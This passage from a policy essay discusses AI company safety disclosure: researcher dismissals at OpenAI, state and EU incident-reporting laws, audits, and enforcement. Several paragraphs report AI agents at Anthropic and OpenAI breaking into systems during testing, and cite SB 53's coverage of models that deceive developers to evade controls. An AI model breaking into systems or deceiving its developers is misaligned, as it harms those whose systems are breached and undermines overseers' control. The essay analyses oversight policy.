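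Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. The two accounts may not fully conflict. A company has legitimate secrets, including unfixed security weaknesses, and someone could reveal one while sincerely trying to make AI safer. A company could also enforce a broad secrecy rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble.

Whatever the reason for them, the dismissals may affect what reviewers learn. The three researchers fear that the way OpenAI communicated about their firing has made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. An employee who is unsure what they may tell METR now has a strong reason to say less. OpenAI's disclosure framework has the same weakness because it depends on staff to flag cases. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* invites reports of safety violations and classes retaliation as misconduct,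 but a written policy can't show how safe employees feel speaking up. A confidential staff survey, run by an outsider before and after dismissals like these, would be better evidence.

### Rules that make disclosure less voluntary

Several laws require, or will soon require, AI companies to disclose some information, but much of it will go to officials. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarizes the rules in New York and California, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) covers the Illinois law.

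| Rule | What large developers must do | What the public sees | Use for comparing companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | Frameworks, plus anonymous yearly totals of incidents from 2027 | Frameworks only |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours | Frameworks | Frameworks only, unless the state names companies |
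| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from 2028 | Have an independent audit every year | Depends on how much of each audit gets published | Possibly good, if auditors use one standard |
| EU code of practice, for companies that sign it | Report serious cybersecurity breaches within 5 days and other serious harm within 15 | Reports go to the authorities, not the public | None |
| EU AI Act, enforced since August 2026 | Let the European Commission evaluate their models | Whatever the Commission announces | Only for companies it examines |

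California's anonymous totals could show whether incidents are becoming more common across the industry, but not which company had them. The state's definition of an incident is also narrow. SB 53 covers a loss of control over a model if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe. It is unclear whether the Hugging Face break-in would qualify, and the German wiki incident almost certainly would not. The Next Web notes that the wiki incident does not fit neatly into the EU's categories either.

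Short reporting deadlines can leave incident reports incomplete or wrong. Anthropic's first search missed a break-in partly because the company was hurrying to disclose the others, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A company that has to report within 72 hours will often have little more than a first guess about the cause. The report would still be useful if the law also required a later correction and the state published both versions.

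Companies may also respond to a legal duty by writing another document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices meet legal requirements in California and the EU. It applies to models that OpenAI has released, but only in some cases to models used internally. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. After that incident, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This rule would cover internal research models too.

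Audits could make it easier to compare companies than incident reports do, provided that auditors ask every company the same questions. If auditors only check whether each company follows its own framework, a company that promises little could pass easily while one that promises more fails. Public reports would then make the more ambitious company look worse.

Enforcement could also discourage companies from being open about incidents. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both had disclosed break-ins by their agents. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts such tests outside the Commission's authority. If opened, the investigations could lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic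 would then be under investigation partly for break-ins that might never have become public if it had not searched for them.

The Commission could reduce this problem by being more lenient with companies that disclose incidents promptly, as aviation regulators are with pilots who report honest mistakes. It could also ask Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI how many of their test records they have searched for break-ins, and publish the answers.
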